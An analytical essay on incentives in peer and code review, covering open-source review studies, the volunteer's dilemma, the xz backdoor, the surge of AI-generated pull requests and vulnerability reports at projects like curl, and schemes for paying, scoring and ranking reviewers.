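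Results from the newest conferences may not show how a duty to review affects the quality of reviewing. ICLR 2027 released its reviews on 29 October 2026 and is due to announce its decisions on 9 December. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese technology news report by 机器之心, describes complaints that soon followed the release, but complaints alone can't show whether reviewing got worse or whether the duty was responsible. NeurIPS 2026 is running a randomized reviewing experiment, but it doesn't test the duty because it assigns people who opted in to different kinds of AI assistance or to none.

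## Volunteer code review and shared responsibility

A conference assigns every paper to particular reviewers, but many open-source projects only announce that a change is waiting and rely on someone volunteering to review it. Often someone does, but each potential reviewer may expect somebody else to do it.

### How a change gets in

Suppose Ines fixes a bug in a program she uses. She submits the fix on GitHub by opening a *pull request*. A maintainer then either *merges* the fix into the official code or closes the request.

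Gerrit, a review tool that several large projects use, has formal rules for who reviews a change and when it can be merged. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways to find reviewers. A change's author can invite them, Gerrit can pick people who know that part of the code, or anyone can answer a request on a mailing list. In *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, Bavota and Russo explain that each reviewer scores the change from −2, which blocks it, to +2, which allows it. One of the most common phrases in the reviews they studied was "looks good to me", usually followed by "but someone else must approve". An automated program often tests separately whether the code builds and runs. A project might require one +2, no −2 and a successful test before Gerrit merges the change.

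Nothing in these rules establishes that the person who gave the +2 read the code.

### Coverage and participation

*Coverage* is the share of changes that went through review. *Participation* is how much reviewers engaged with those changes, for example by discussing them. If one person approves every change within ten seconds, the project has full coverage but almost no participation.

McIntosh and colleagues compared both measures with later defects in the open-source projects Qt (a toolkit for building applications), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). For each component of a release, they counted the defects developers fixed in the following six months. They used regression to control for other likely causes, including the component's size and complexity, its earlier defects, how much it had changed and how many people had worked on it.

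Components with higher review coverage had significantly fewer defects in only two of the four releases studied, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. In Qt 5.1.0, 11% of fully reviewed components had a later defect, compared with 35% of the others, but coverage explained nothing further once the model included component size and the number of occasional contributors. Code with many occasional contributors may be both harder to get right and less consistently reviewed.

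The researchers then looked at participation, using only components with full coverage, which left too few in VTK to analyse. In both Qt releases and in ITK, components where more changes went in without discussion had more defects. In Qt 5.0.0, defects also rose with the share of changes that only the author had approved. The model predicts five additional defects in a typical component when that share reaches 84%. (It rounds fractions up, so "five" means more than four, and a prediction of one defect could stand for a tenth of a defect.)

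Neglect could explain some of this. In several Qt components that kept old programs working, more than 90% of changes went in without discussion, and McIntosh and colleagues suggest that the team may have shifted its attention to newer features. Developers who lose interest in a component may discuss it less and also write and test it less carefully. Popular code, by contrast, attracts more discussion but also more bug reports, which could make discussion look less useful than it is.

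Bavota and Russo studied individual changes in Android, the office suite LibreOffice and the numerical program Scilab. They traced each bug fix to the change that last altered the faulty lines. In LibreOffice, 5.6% of unreviewed changes later needed such a fix, compared with 2.8% of reviewed ones. They report that the odds of needing a fix were 2.1 to 4.0 times as high for unreviewed changes, depending on the project, although their published counts for Android give 6.7 instead of 4.0.

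Larger changes contain more lines that could be faulty, so size is an obvious confounder. It might explain the results in Android, where the reviewed changes were smaller, but it can't explain those in LibreOffice or Scilab, where they were larger. The comparison also doesn't adjust for who wrote the change. "Unreviewed" means only that the researchers found no matching Gerrit review by someone other than the author. McIntosh and colleagues had dropped Android and LibreOffice from their own study because they could link so few changes to reviews.

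Bavota and Russo found no significant relationship between bugs and the number of comments. This seems to conflict with the results from Qt and ITK, but the studies made different comparisons. McIntosh and colleagues compared some discussion with none, while Bavota and Russo compared more comments with fewer, because every reviewed change in their data had at least one comment. Many of these comments merely approved the change.

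Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) found in *Investigating Code Review Quality* that 54% of reviewed changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, introduced bugs. The reviewer's workload and experience and the number of developers involved were associated with whether bugs got through. Bavota and Russo's figure for reviewed changes was between 3% and 5%. Such a wide gap probably reflects how each project records its bugs more than how carefully its reviewers work, so only comparisons within a project mean much.

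*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) comes closest to measuring rubber-stamping ("LGTM" is short for "looks good to me"). In five large software projects, 64.7% of pull requests had reviews without comments. When the researchers read a sample, they judged comment-free reviews superficial 3.5 times as often as commented ones. Contributors were also more likely to add code that the approver had never seen after a comment-free approval. But the related bug reports were no more likely to be reopened. A lack of comments is therefore a warning sign, though a weak one for any single review.

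None of these studies assigned changes to review at random. Their results are consistent with review preventing bugs, and engaged review preventing more, but can't show how many bugs either prevents.

### Do many eyes find all bugs?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in his influential 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If five people each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw when they look, at least one of them will find it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), provided that all five look.

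The *volunteer's dilemma*, a model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, examines that assumption. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them checks the change. Checking costs c, which is less than b. One check is enough, and nobody knows what the others will do. (In the earlier inequality, b was a benefit that only the person checking received. Here everyone receives it, whoever does the work.)

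Suppose each person skips the check with probability q. Someone who checks ends up with b − c. Someone who skips gets b unless all the others skip too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If one option were better, everyone would choose it, and then it would no longer be better. The two must therefore be equal, so q^(n−1) = c/b. The probability that all n people skip is q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

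If the effort of checking equals a quarter of its benefit to each person (c/b = 0.25), nobody checks 6% of the time with two people and 18% of the time with five. Each person's chance of checking falls from 75% to 29%, because each relies more on the rest. As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises toward 25%.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely and colleagues tested Raymond's claim on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They analysed about 159,000 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size.

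The volunteer's dilemma would predict this, but we would see the same pattern if developers called in extra reviewers for risky code. In LibreOffice and Scilab, by contrast, changes that later caused bugs had slightly fewer reviewers than other changes. Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on earlier vulnerability fixes. The model can't account for this because it treats everyone as equally able to find the flaw.

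It also fails where a project makes someone responsible. Chromium requires approval from an owner of the affected part of the code, and Mozilla has module owners with a similar role. The volunteer's dilemma has a second stable outcome, in which one person always checks because nobody else will. Everyone knows who that person is when a project names an owner, or when a swap like Fedora's gives each package one reviewer.

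Even when there are no owners, reviewers on a public site can see that a change has no comments and step in. Approving a change without checking it removes that signal. If Tom approves Ines's change without reading it, Maria and Karl will think it has been reviewed and move on, whereas they could have seen it was still waiting if he had said nothing.

### The xz backdoor

A named owner helps only if that person has time and is trustworthy. The xz compression tools are part of most Linux systems, and for years one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on them. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. In 2022 accounts with little or no history in the project complained on its mailing list about slow progress and pressed for another maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan took on more of the work and eventually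 gained the authority to merge changes and publish releases.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor that would have given its creators access to many of the computers that installed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor the next month while investigating why logins on a test system took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most people run.

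Millions of people depended on xz and anyone could have offered to review it, but almost nobody except Collin did so regularly, and it was the attacker who eased the shortage of reviewers.

Freund found the xz backdoor because of a delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided, and he wasn't reviewing xz at the time. Defenders of Raymond's claim can still fairly point out that he was an outsider and that open code made the backdoor easier to investigate.

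Jia Tan's good record would also have made careful checking seem less necessary. A busy maintainer is usually right to spend less time checking a contributor whose last hundred changes were fine, because that record is good evidence of competence. But it is much weaker evidence of good intentions when someone is willing to spend two years building it. We can't tell from this one case how many similar attempts have failed or gone unnoticed.

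### Cheap submissions, scarce review

Until recently, writing a plausible code change took a fair amount of work and some knowledge of the project, which limited how many changes maintainers received. AI has removed much of that limit.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a projection of the trends from 2023 and 2024. Pull requests were 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects. The share that maintainers merged fell by only 1% overall, but by 18% among one-time contributors.

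Regular contributors submitted about 96% of the extra pull requests, so the increase doesn't quite fit the common picture of a flood of strangers. The number of issues (bug reports and requests) was 8% below the projection, although the researchers had expected it to rise. The study has no comparison group without access to AI, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

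Since then, complaints have become much more common. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop" (low-quality AI output) or a similar term. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, and was still 335 in July.

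Maintainers merged only 11 of them, but maintainers rarely label something slop and then accept it, so this number doesn't measure how good AI-written code is. The count of 76 projects is a minimum, since others may use different labels or none. It could also have risen partly because the word "slop" became fashionable. Two projects account for 42% of the cases.

Maintainers gave reasons ranging from failed tests to changes that made no sense. In 117 cases they said only that the change looked AI-generated, and often they gave no reason. Half of the unmerged requests were closed within about six and a half hours. Some of these rejections must have been careless, the counterpart of rubber-stamping. A maintainer who turns away a good fix loses it and perhaps a future contributor, but merging a bad change may mean years of repairs. Rejecting suspicious work quickly can therefore be reasonable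 for the maintainer even when it is unfair to the author.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that GitHub's automated reviewer sped up reviews of people's pull requests, but that projects adopting it received more submissions and had more reviewing to do.

### What happened at curl

Security reports to curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data over the internet, show the change in more detail. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that it received three or four reports a week in September 2025. Several of the security team's seven members usually worked on each report, for hours to days. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), he described a stretch of days with about ten new reports each, roughly twenty times the earlier rate.

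At first the main problem was worthless reports. Curl paid people who found vulnerabilities until January 2026. Afroz and colleagues report that by then the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

More recently, many reports have been correct. The October release of curl came with 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026, and the team confirmed another five within days. A correct report takes more of a maintainer's time than a false one, because someone also has to write the fix, test it and warn users. Better AI can therefore make the software safer while adding to the maintainers' workload.

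Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls this part of a survival strategy for maintainers who are close to their limits. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly more time to exploit the flaws and that each report will take as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026), he invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability.

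The volunteer's dilemma gives some reason to doubt that an open invitation will bring much help. But the maintainers still label every report and make the final decision, so even a report that attracts no comments should get examined. The change can help only if outsiders' comments save the team more time than they take to read.

### Closing the door

Other projects have restricted what they accept. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit, and penalises low-effort AI work, according to Afroz and colleagues. The Linux kernel has moved duplicate AI-generated reports off its private security list. Some projects accept contributions only by invitation. Raskin and colleagues add that Codeberg, a code-hosting site, has banned AI-generated contributions, and that GitHub has introduced ways to limit submissions from outsiders. Curl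 now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

Only a minority of projects seem to ban AI completely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of projects' AI policies in which 78% allowed AI assistance and 51% required contributors to disclose it. But disclosure is hard to enforce. Only 14% of the authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample had mentioned AI in their submissions, though some projects may not have asked, and some of those accused of using AI may not have used it.

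Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which responses they would be likely to adopt:

| Response | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | 71% |
| Making contributors show they understand their change | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Verified identity, or endorsement by a trusted member | 39% |
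| Rotating the first checks, or asking the community to help | 34% |

The least popular option is the only one that would recruit more reviewers. Respondents may have expected few volunteers, or thought that training them would take too long. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and people who answer a survey about AI submissions may be unusually worried about such submissions.

Endorsement, or *vouching*, requires an established contributor to vouch for a newcomer before the newcomer can submit work. It can keep out people who send the same AI-generated change to fifty projects, because they have no one to ask. It offers little protection against someone like Jia Tan, whom an honest maintainer would have endorsed. Contributors can also trade endorsements. If Maria vouches for Tom's friend and Tom vouches for hers, they are again exchanging favours, unless the person who vouches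 loses something when the newcomer turns out badly.

All these barriers also exclude some people who would have become reviewers. Most of today's maintainers began as outsiders whose first contribution was a small change, so a project that turns newcomers away may save time now but have fewer people to share the work later.

### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Suppose, in the volunteer's dilemma, that AI reduces the effort of looking for a flaw from a quarter of the benefit of finding it to a hundredth. With five potential searchers, the chance that nobody looks falls from 18% to 0.3%. But the average number who look rises from about 1.5 to 3.4, so several people may report the same flaw. The project would then have the many eyes Raymond described, and a few maintainers would have to read all the reports.

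The clearest figures come from Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic uses its models to find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's count from May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
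| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still waiting tripled.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a lower count. Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only entries whose ledger status is "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repairs. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates, as one would expect from the model.

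Poireault's figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which reports that the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between September and November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it, like Anthropic, has an interest in the subject. Much of the gap may be due to delay, because a flaw that maintainers learned about in October could easily take until the new year to fix.

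Checking the reports is a bottleneck even before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company has too few people to validate what its models find. By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94.2% of them real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because they had asked for everything, so those maintainers had to judge for themselves whether the flaws were real.

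Curl's maintainers judged Anthropic's reports much less favorably than the security firms did. VulnCheck reports that of the 34 they had published, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. That is a rejection rate of about three-quarters among those they had decided. One project's results can't establish the error rate for all 680, and the two groups also used different criteria. The firms counted a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Stenberg says that many recent reports to curl depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and that he intends to reject more of them when they don't harm any users.

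## Paying, scoring and ranking reviewers

Open-source projects lack willing reviewers, but recruiting more isn't enough, because they can still review badly. Journals and funders have tried to encourage better work with money, prizes, rankings and credits. There is good evidence that such rewards make reviewers faster, mixed evidence that they bring in more reviewers, and little evidence on whether they make reviewers more careful.

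Paying a fee for every completed review doesn't change the inequality b + aF > c, because careless reviewers collect the fee too. Withholding the fee from careless reviewers raises F, the loss from being caught, but the journal still has to catch them.

### Three journals that paid

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran a randomized experiment with about 1,500 reviewers at the Journal of Public Economics. One group had six weeks to review a paper, a second had four weeks, a third had four weeks and a $100 gift card for meeting the deadline, and a fourth was told that the journal would publish their turnaround times. The shorter deadline cut the median review time by about 12 days and cost nothing. The gift card cut it by another eight days. Publishing turnaround times had a smaller effect, but *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* notes that such social incentives worked especially well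 on tenured professors. None of the treatments had much effect on how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were.

Payment had a smaller effect at Critical Care Medicine, a medical journal. From September 2023 to March 2024, its invitations offered reviewers $250 during alternate two-week blocks. Cotton, Alam and colleagues report in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* that reviewers accepted 53% of the 414 invitations with an offer and 48% of the 301 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on finished reviews was clearer, with 50% of paid invitations leading to a review, compared with 42% of unpaid ones. Among reviewers who accepted, 94% of the paid group and 88% of the unpaid group completed a review. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner.

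The journal's editors scored 205 of the 333 reviews for quality and found no difference between the groups. Both had a median score of 75 out of 100, according to the team's conference abstract, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) describes the scale, which reserved scores above 90 for exceptional work, such as re-running the methods or catching something important that others had missed. But an editor can't mark a reviewer down for missing an error that the editor also missed.

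According to the conference abstract, paying $250 for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. Most of that would go to people who would have reviewed anyway. At the unpaid rate, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews instead of 206, so the journal spent $51,500 on about 31 extra reviews, or roughly $1,650 each. This figure is very uncertain, because the data are also consistent with almost no effect from payment.

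Biology Open, a journal run by the non-profit Company of Biologists, recruits reviewers in advance and pays them £220 per manuscript, but only if the review is on time and an editor considers it good enough. In *Fast & Fair peer review*, Gorelick and Clark (2025) describe a pilot in which all 20 manuscripts received a decision within seven working days. The pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, of which reviewers received £16,820, according to *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), an article from EASE, an association of science editors. That is at least £2,500 per manuscript, most of it spent on things other than reviewers' fees.

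The journal then made paid review its default. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that reviewers accepted 67% of paid invitations and 23% of conventional ones. This comparison makes the scheme look more effective than it is, because people in the paid pool had already agreed to review for the journal.

| Journal | Invitations accepted | Speed | Quality, as editors judged it |
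|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Public Economics | Little change | 8 days faster, beyond the effect of the deadline | Little change |
| Critical Care Medicine | 53% paid, 48% unpaid | 11 days paid, 12 unpaid | Same median score |
| Biology Open | 67% paid, 23% unpaid | First decision in 5.5 working days paid, 37.7 unpaid | Fewer low scores when paid |

The Biology Open figures don't come from a randomized trial, and the journal changed other things in the same period, including publishing the reviews of accepted papers. Gorelick (2026), its editor-in-chief, argues in *Biology Open 2025* that a steady acceptance rate of 33% to 35% shows that reviewing stayed rigorous. But, as at ICML, the rate could have held steady even if decisions got worse. The fall in low-scoring reviews is better evidence, but the editors presumably knew which reviewers were being paid and may have hesitated to deny a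 colleague £220.

The size of the fee also limits how well it can deter careless reviews. If a reviewer values an hour at £40, the £220 fee is worth 5.5 hours. Using the earlier figures, checking a paper takes four hours and brings the reviewer a benefit worth one hour, for a net loss of three. The threat of losing the fee therefore makes careful work worthwhile only if editors catch at least 55% of careless reviews (3/5.5).

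### A laboratory test of flat fees

Some researchers worry that payment makes reviewers less conscientious. In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács tested this with 136 students in a game that simulated publishing. An "editor" received ten units of money and chose how many to invest in an "author". The experimenters tripled the investment, and the author decided how much to give back. A "reviewer" saw how an author had behaved in an earlier round and rated them negative, neutral or positive. The next editor saw this rating before investing.

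| What the reviewer earned | Average investment | Average amount returned |
|---|---|---|
| (No reviewer) | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Nothing | 5.07 | 6.87 |
| A flat fee of ten units | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| The same as the editor | 5.21 | 6.42 |
| The same as the author | 4.50 | 4.75 |

Unpaid reviewers were stricter. The authors they rated positively had returned about a third of their money on average, compared with a quarter or less for those rated positively by reviewers on a flat fee. Bravo and colleagues explain this by *motivation crowding*, the idea that payment turns a moral duty into a transaction. Overall, matching the reviewer's pay to the editor's worked about as well as not paying reviewers, but cooperation under that scheme declined in the second half of the game.

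Each pay scheme had only one session of about 27 students, who played together for 30 rounds. A few selfish players early on could have made a whole session less cooperative, yet the statistical tests treated the students as independent. The flat fee was also only 25 euro cents a round.

The result conflicts less with the journal experiments than it seems to. Reviewers in the game saw exactly what the author had done, so the game measured how strict they were, not whether they would spend four hours looking for a flaw. At the Journal of Public Economics, reviewers who had received gift cards were no slower after the payments ended than those who had never received them, which is some evidence against crowding out, at least for speed.

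### Judging one's rivals

When places are limited, a reviewer who is also an applicant can gain by marking others down. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) tested this with an "art exhibition game", which Balietti describes in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. In each round, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one version of the game, each displayed picture earned its creator a fixed amount of money, and in the other, the successful artists shared a reward.

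Many reviewers in the competitive version deliberately gave low scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers in that version agreed with each other less. The researchers also asked 620 outsiders to rate the pictures. Judged by those ratings, the competitive version rejected many more good pictures than the other version and accepted fewer poor ones. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative, though not more creative on average.

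Because the researchers controlled how the rewards worked, the experiment is good evidence that rivalry itself can distort reviews. The distortion may be smaller at a conference with 20,000 papers, where one rival hardly affects anyone's chances, than in a pool of 30 grant applications, where one rival might matter.

### Groups that judge each other

*Impartial selection* means choosing winners so that no reviewer's verdict can affect their own chances. The usual method is to split the applicants into two groups. Each group reviews only the other's work, and the organiser fills a fixed number of places from each. If Maria is in the first group, she can ruin the chances of someone in the second, but the place will go to another member of that group.

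Giving each group a fixed number of places makes selection somewhat less accurate. Suppose 20 people compete for four grants, and the organiser splits them at random into two groups of ten and picks the best two from each. Even if every judgment is perfect, the four strongest applicants all win only if they are divided evenly between the groups, which happens 42% of the time. About half the time, three of them are in one group and one of those three misses out. In the remaining 9% of cases, all four are in the same group and two miss out. On average, about one grant in six goes to the wrong person. The proportion is smaller in larger competitions. With 2,000 applicants and 500 places, only about eight of the best 500 would miss out.

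Splitting applicants also deprives some papers of their most suitable reviewers. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, measured this loss with the similarity scores conferences use to match reviewers' expertise to papers. In the worst case, a random split keeps about half of the total similarity, because a paper's ideal reviewer is about as likely to be in its own group as in the other one. On data from ICLR 2018, the loss was 16.8%.

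Choosing the split carefully reduces the loss. When each person writes one review, the ideal assignment always consists of circles. A circle of four, such as Maria, Tom, Ines and Karl's, loses nothing if Maria and Ines go into one group and Tom and Karl into the other, because every review still crosses between groups. In a circle of three, two members have to share a group, which rules out one of the three reviews. Dhull and colleagues' method gives up the weakest match in each odd circle, so it always keeps at least two-thirds of the total similarity. A version for real conferences, where people write several papers and reviews, has no such guarantee but lost 11.7% on the ICLR data. Removing the 53 reviewers with more than three papers each reduced the loss to 8.9%.

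These percentages measure how well reviewers match papers, not how many errors they miss. A reviewer with a slightly lower similarity score may review the paper just as well.

Impartial selection removes a reason to be harsh, but Maria and Tom can still trade lenient reviews because they are in different groups and can review each other. Maria also has no new reason to read carefully, since her reviews no longer affect her own chances.

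### Applicants for telescope time

Astronomers compete for time on large telescopes, and observatories traditionally ask a panel of experts to read all the proposals. In *Telescope Time Without Tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) suggested that applicants review each other's proposals instead, and that an applicant's own proposal should move up the list if their rankings agreed with everyone else's.

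The US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted this scheme for a 2013 pilot in its sensors programme. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules. NSF put applicants in groups of 25 to 40 and gave each applicant 30 days to review and rank seven proposals from their group. Anyone who missed the deadline had their own proposal disqualified, much as at the machine-learning conferences. NSF told reviewers to rank the proposals in the order they thought the whole group would choose, rather than by personal preference.

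NSF combined the rankings into one list and measured each reviewer's disagreement with it, Q, by adding up how many places each of the seven proposals was out of position. Q is 0 for perfect agreement and 24 for the exact reverse. The reviewer's own proposal then received a bonus of

2g(24 − Q)/24

where g is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals. (NSF calls this gap a.) Perfect agreement is therefore worth about two places on the list.

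The bonus discourages reviewers from ranking rivals unfairly low. A reviewer who otherwise agrees with the group but puts the best proposal last raises Q to 12 and loses one place. They gain at most one place in return, and only if the rival ends up below them.

But a careless reviewer also does fairly well. Someone who ranks the seven proposals at random has an average Q of 16, which earns two-thirds of a place. NSF illustrates its formula with a ranking that has a Q of 18, which is worse than the random average but would still earn half a place. NSF discouraged ties but allowed them. If it placed tied proposals in the middle of the ranking, a reviewer who ranked all seven equal would have a Q of 12 and gain a whole place.

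Whether the bonus justifies the work depends on how closely careful reviewers agree. Suppose there are 30 applicants, a grant is worth 1,000 hours of work to each of them, and none of them knows where they will rank. Moving up one place then raises the chance of funding by one in 30, which is worth about 33 hours. A careful reviewer who matches the group perfectly gains 1.33 places over a random guesser, or 44 hours, which is more than the 28 hours needed for seven reviews at four hours each. A careful reviewer with a Q of 12 gains only a third of a place over the guesser, or 11 hours, so guessing would have been the better choice.

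The bonus can also penalize the reviewer who did the best work. Suppose the other reviewers rank a proposal second, but Ines finds a fatal flaw in it that they all missed. If she ranks it last and otherwise agrees with the group, her Q is 10 and she loses 0.83 of a place. Reviewers couldn't discuss the proposals, so she would have had no way to persuade the others.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, analysed the scheme before the pilot began. They concluded that as few as two colluding applicants could do significant harm and the process favoured uncontroversial proposals. Impartial selection wasn't an option because NSF needed overlapping reviews to produce a single ranking and so ruled out separate subgroups.

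Observatories have since shown that review by applicants can work on a large scale. The European Southern Observatory tried it on volunteers' proposals, which its usual panels also reviewed. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020) found the results statistically indistinguishable from those of a panel. But the applicants' rankings didn't affect who received telescope time, so they had nothing to gain by marking down a rival. As in other duplicate reviews, agreement between the two processes doesn't prove that either was careful.

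ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, used the method in its actual proposal review in 2021. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) report that more than 1,000 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals, and that about 90% of assignments matched the reviewer's expertise. Applicants found 73% of the comments helpful, and rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers'. Their main complaints were poor comments and widely differing ranks. ALMA rejects the proposals of applicants who don't complete their reviews, but it doesn't give a bonus for agreement.

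### The reviewer who always writes 3

Rewarding agreement is even riskier when reviewers give scores instead of rankings. Suppose 80% of proposals deserve a 3 and the rest deserve a 4, and that a careful reviewer gives the right score 90% of the time. Two careful reviewers agree on 82% of proposals, because either both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1). Karl reads nothing and always writes 3. His careful colleagues write 3 on 74% of proposals, so he agrees with them that often. Reading every proposal carefully would raise his agreement by only eight percentage points.

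If careful reviewers are right only 75% of the time, they agree with each other on 62.5% of proposals, and Karl agrees with them on 65%. He now scores better than they do. In general, reading raises a reviewer's agreement by

(p − t)(2p − 1)

where p is the accuracy of careful reviewers and t is the share of proposals that deserve a 3. As long as careful reviewers do better than a coin toss, reading helps only if p is greater than t. Agreement is therefore a poor reward when most submissions are alike and the exceptions are hard to spot. And if everyone copies Karl, they all agree 100% of the time.

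*Peer-prediction* methods try to reward only the agreement that comes from reading the submission. The original method, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts a colleague's. It requires the organiser to know in advance how common each score is and how reviewers' judgments tend to be related.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed the need for that knowledge when each reviewer handles several similar items. Their method scores two reviewers by how often they agree on the same proposal, minus how often their scores match on different proposals. Karl's 3s match a careful colleague's scores 74% of the time in both cases, so he earns nothing. Two careful reviewers with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of shared proposals and 62% of different ones, so they earn 20 points. With 75% accuracy, they still earn eight. Reviewers also earn nothing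 if they all write 3.

The method assumes that reviewers can agree about a particular proposal only by judging its quality, which is often false. If Karl and Tom both give a 4 to every proposal from a famous university and a 3 to all the rest, their marks will always match on shared proposals and match much less often on different ones, so the method will reward them. Gao and colleagues, whose model of peer grading resembles the inequality, proved that peer prediction can't rule this out whenever reviewers share a cue that takes little effort to notice. They also found that simply comparing some marks with a trusted grader's gave stronger incentives and needed fewer checks than a large class of peer-prediction methods.

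Even without easy-to-spot cues, none of these methods helps Ines. They pay her for agreeing with her colleagues, and she disagrees with them when she reports a flaw that only she noticed.

### Prizes and credits

Many conferences give their best reviewers awards, which cost little and look good on a CV. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, point out that fewer than 3% of the winners in their field have less than five years' experience, and propose a separate prize for newcomers. The 3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of reviewers were new. Awards also do little to encourage reviewers who have no realistic chance of winning.

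Credits reach everyone who reviews. In *Position*, Zhong proposes "OpenReview Points", a currency that machine-learning conferences would share, named after the website that many of them use for reviewing. An ordinary review might earn one point and an emergency review two, with three more for an outstanding reviewer. The suggested prices are:

| Benefit | Points |
|---|---|
| Declining an assigned reviewing duty | 5 |
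| Exempting a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| An extra expert reviewer for a borderline paper | 50 |
| Free conference registration | 100 |

Organisers could also deduct points for poor work. The point values are only examples, but they show why the values must be set carefully. A reviewer who handles five papers at one conference earns enough to skip reviewing at the next. If everyone did that, each conference would have half as many reviewers. At four hours a review, free registration would take 400 hours of ordinary reviewing. But the extra expert would earn 50 points for a single review, so a collusion ring would have good reason to request an extra expert and put one of its own members in the role, unless the organisers chose the expert.

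Quorum, an information-technology journal launched in September 2026, already runs on credits. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review*, by its founding editor, Murat Ozer, explains that a scholar earns one credit for the first review of each manuscript and spends one to submit a paper. Nobody can earn a credit until there are papers to review, so the journal starts by letting in up to 20 invited papers without a credit. When Ozer simulated the journal without these invitations, nobody submitted a paper in two years.

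Each Quorum paper needs three reviews, but its author has to do only one in return. If people reviewed only when they needed a credit, the journal would get a third of the reviews it required. The other two-thirds have to come from people reviewing for other reasons. The simulation gets these reviews because its scholars accept an average of 40% of invitations however many credits they have. After two simulated years, the average member had 3.7 unused credits. Real scholars with unused credits might stop accepting invitations, and the simulation can't show whether they would.

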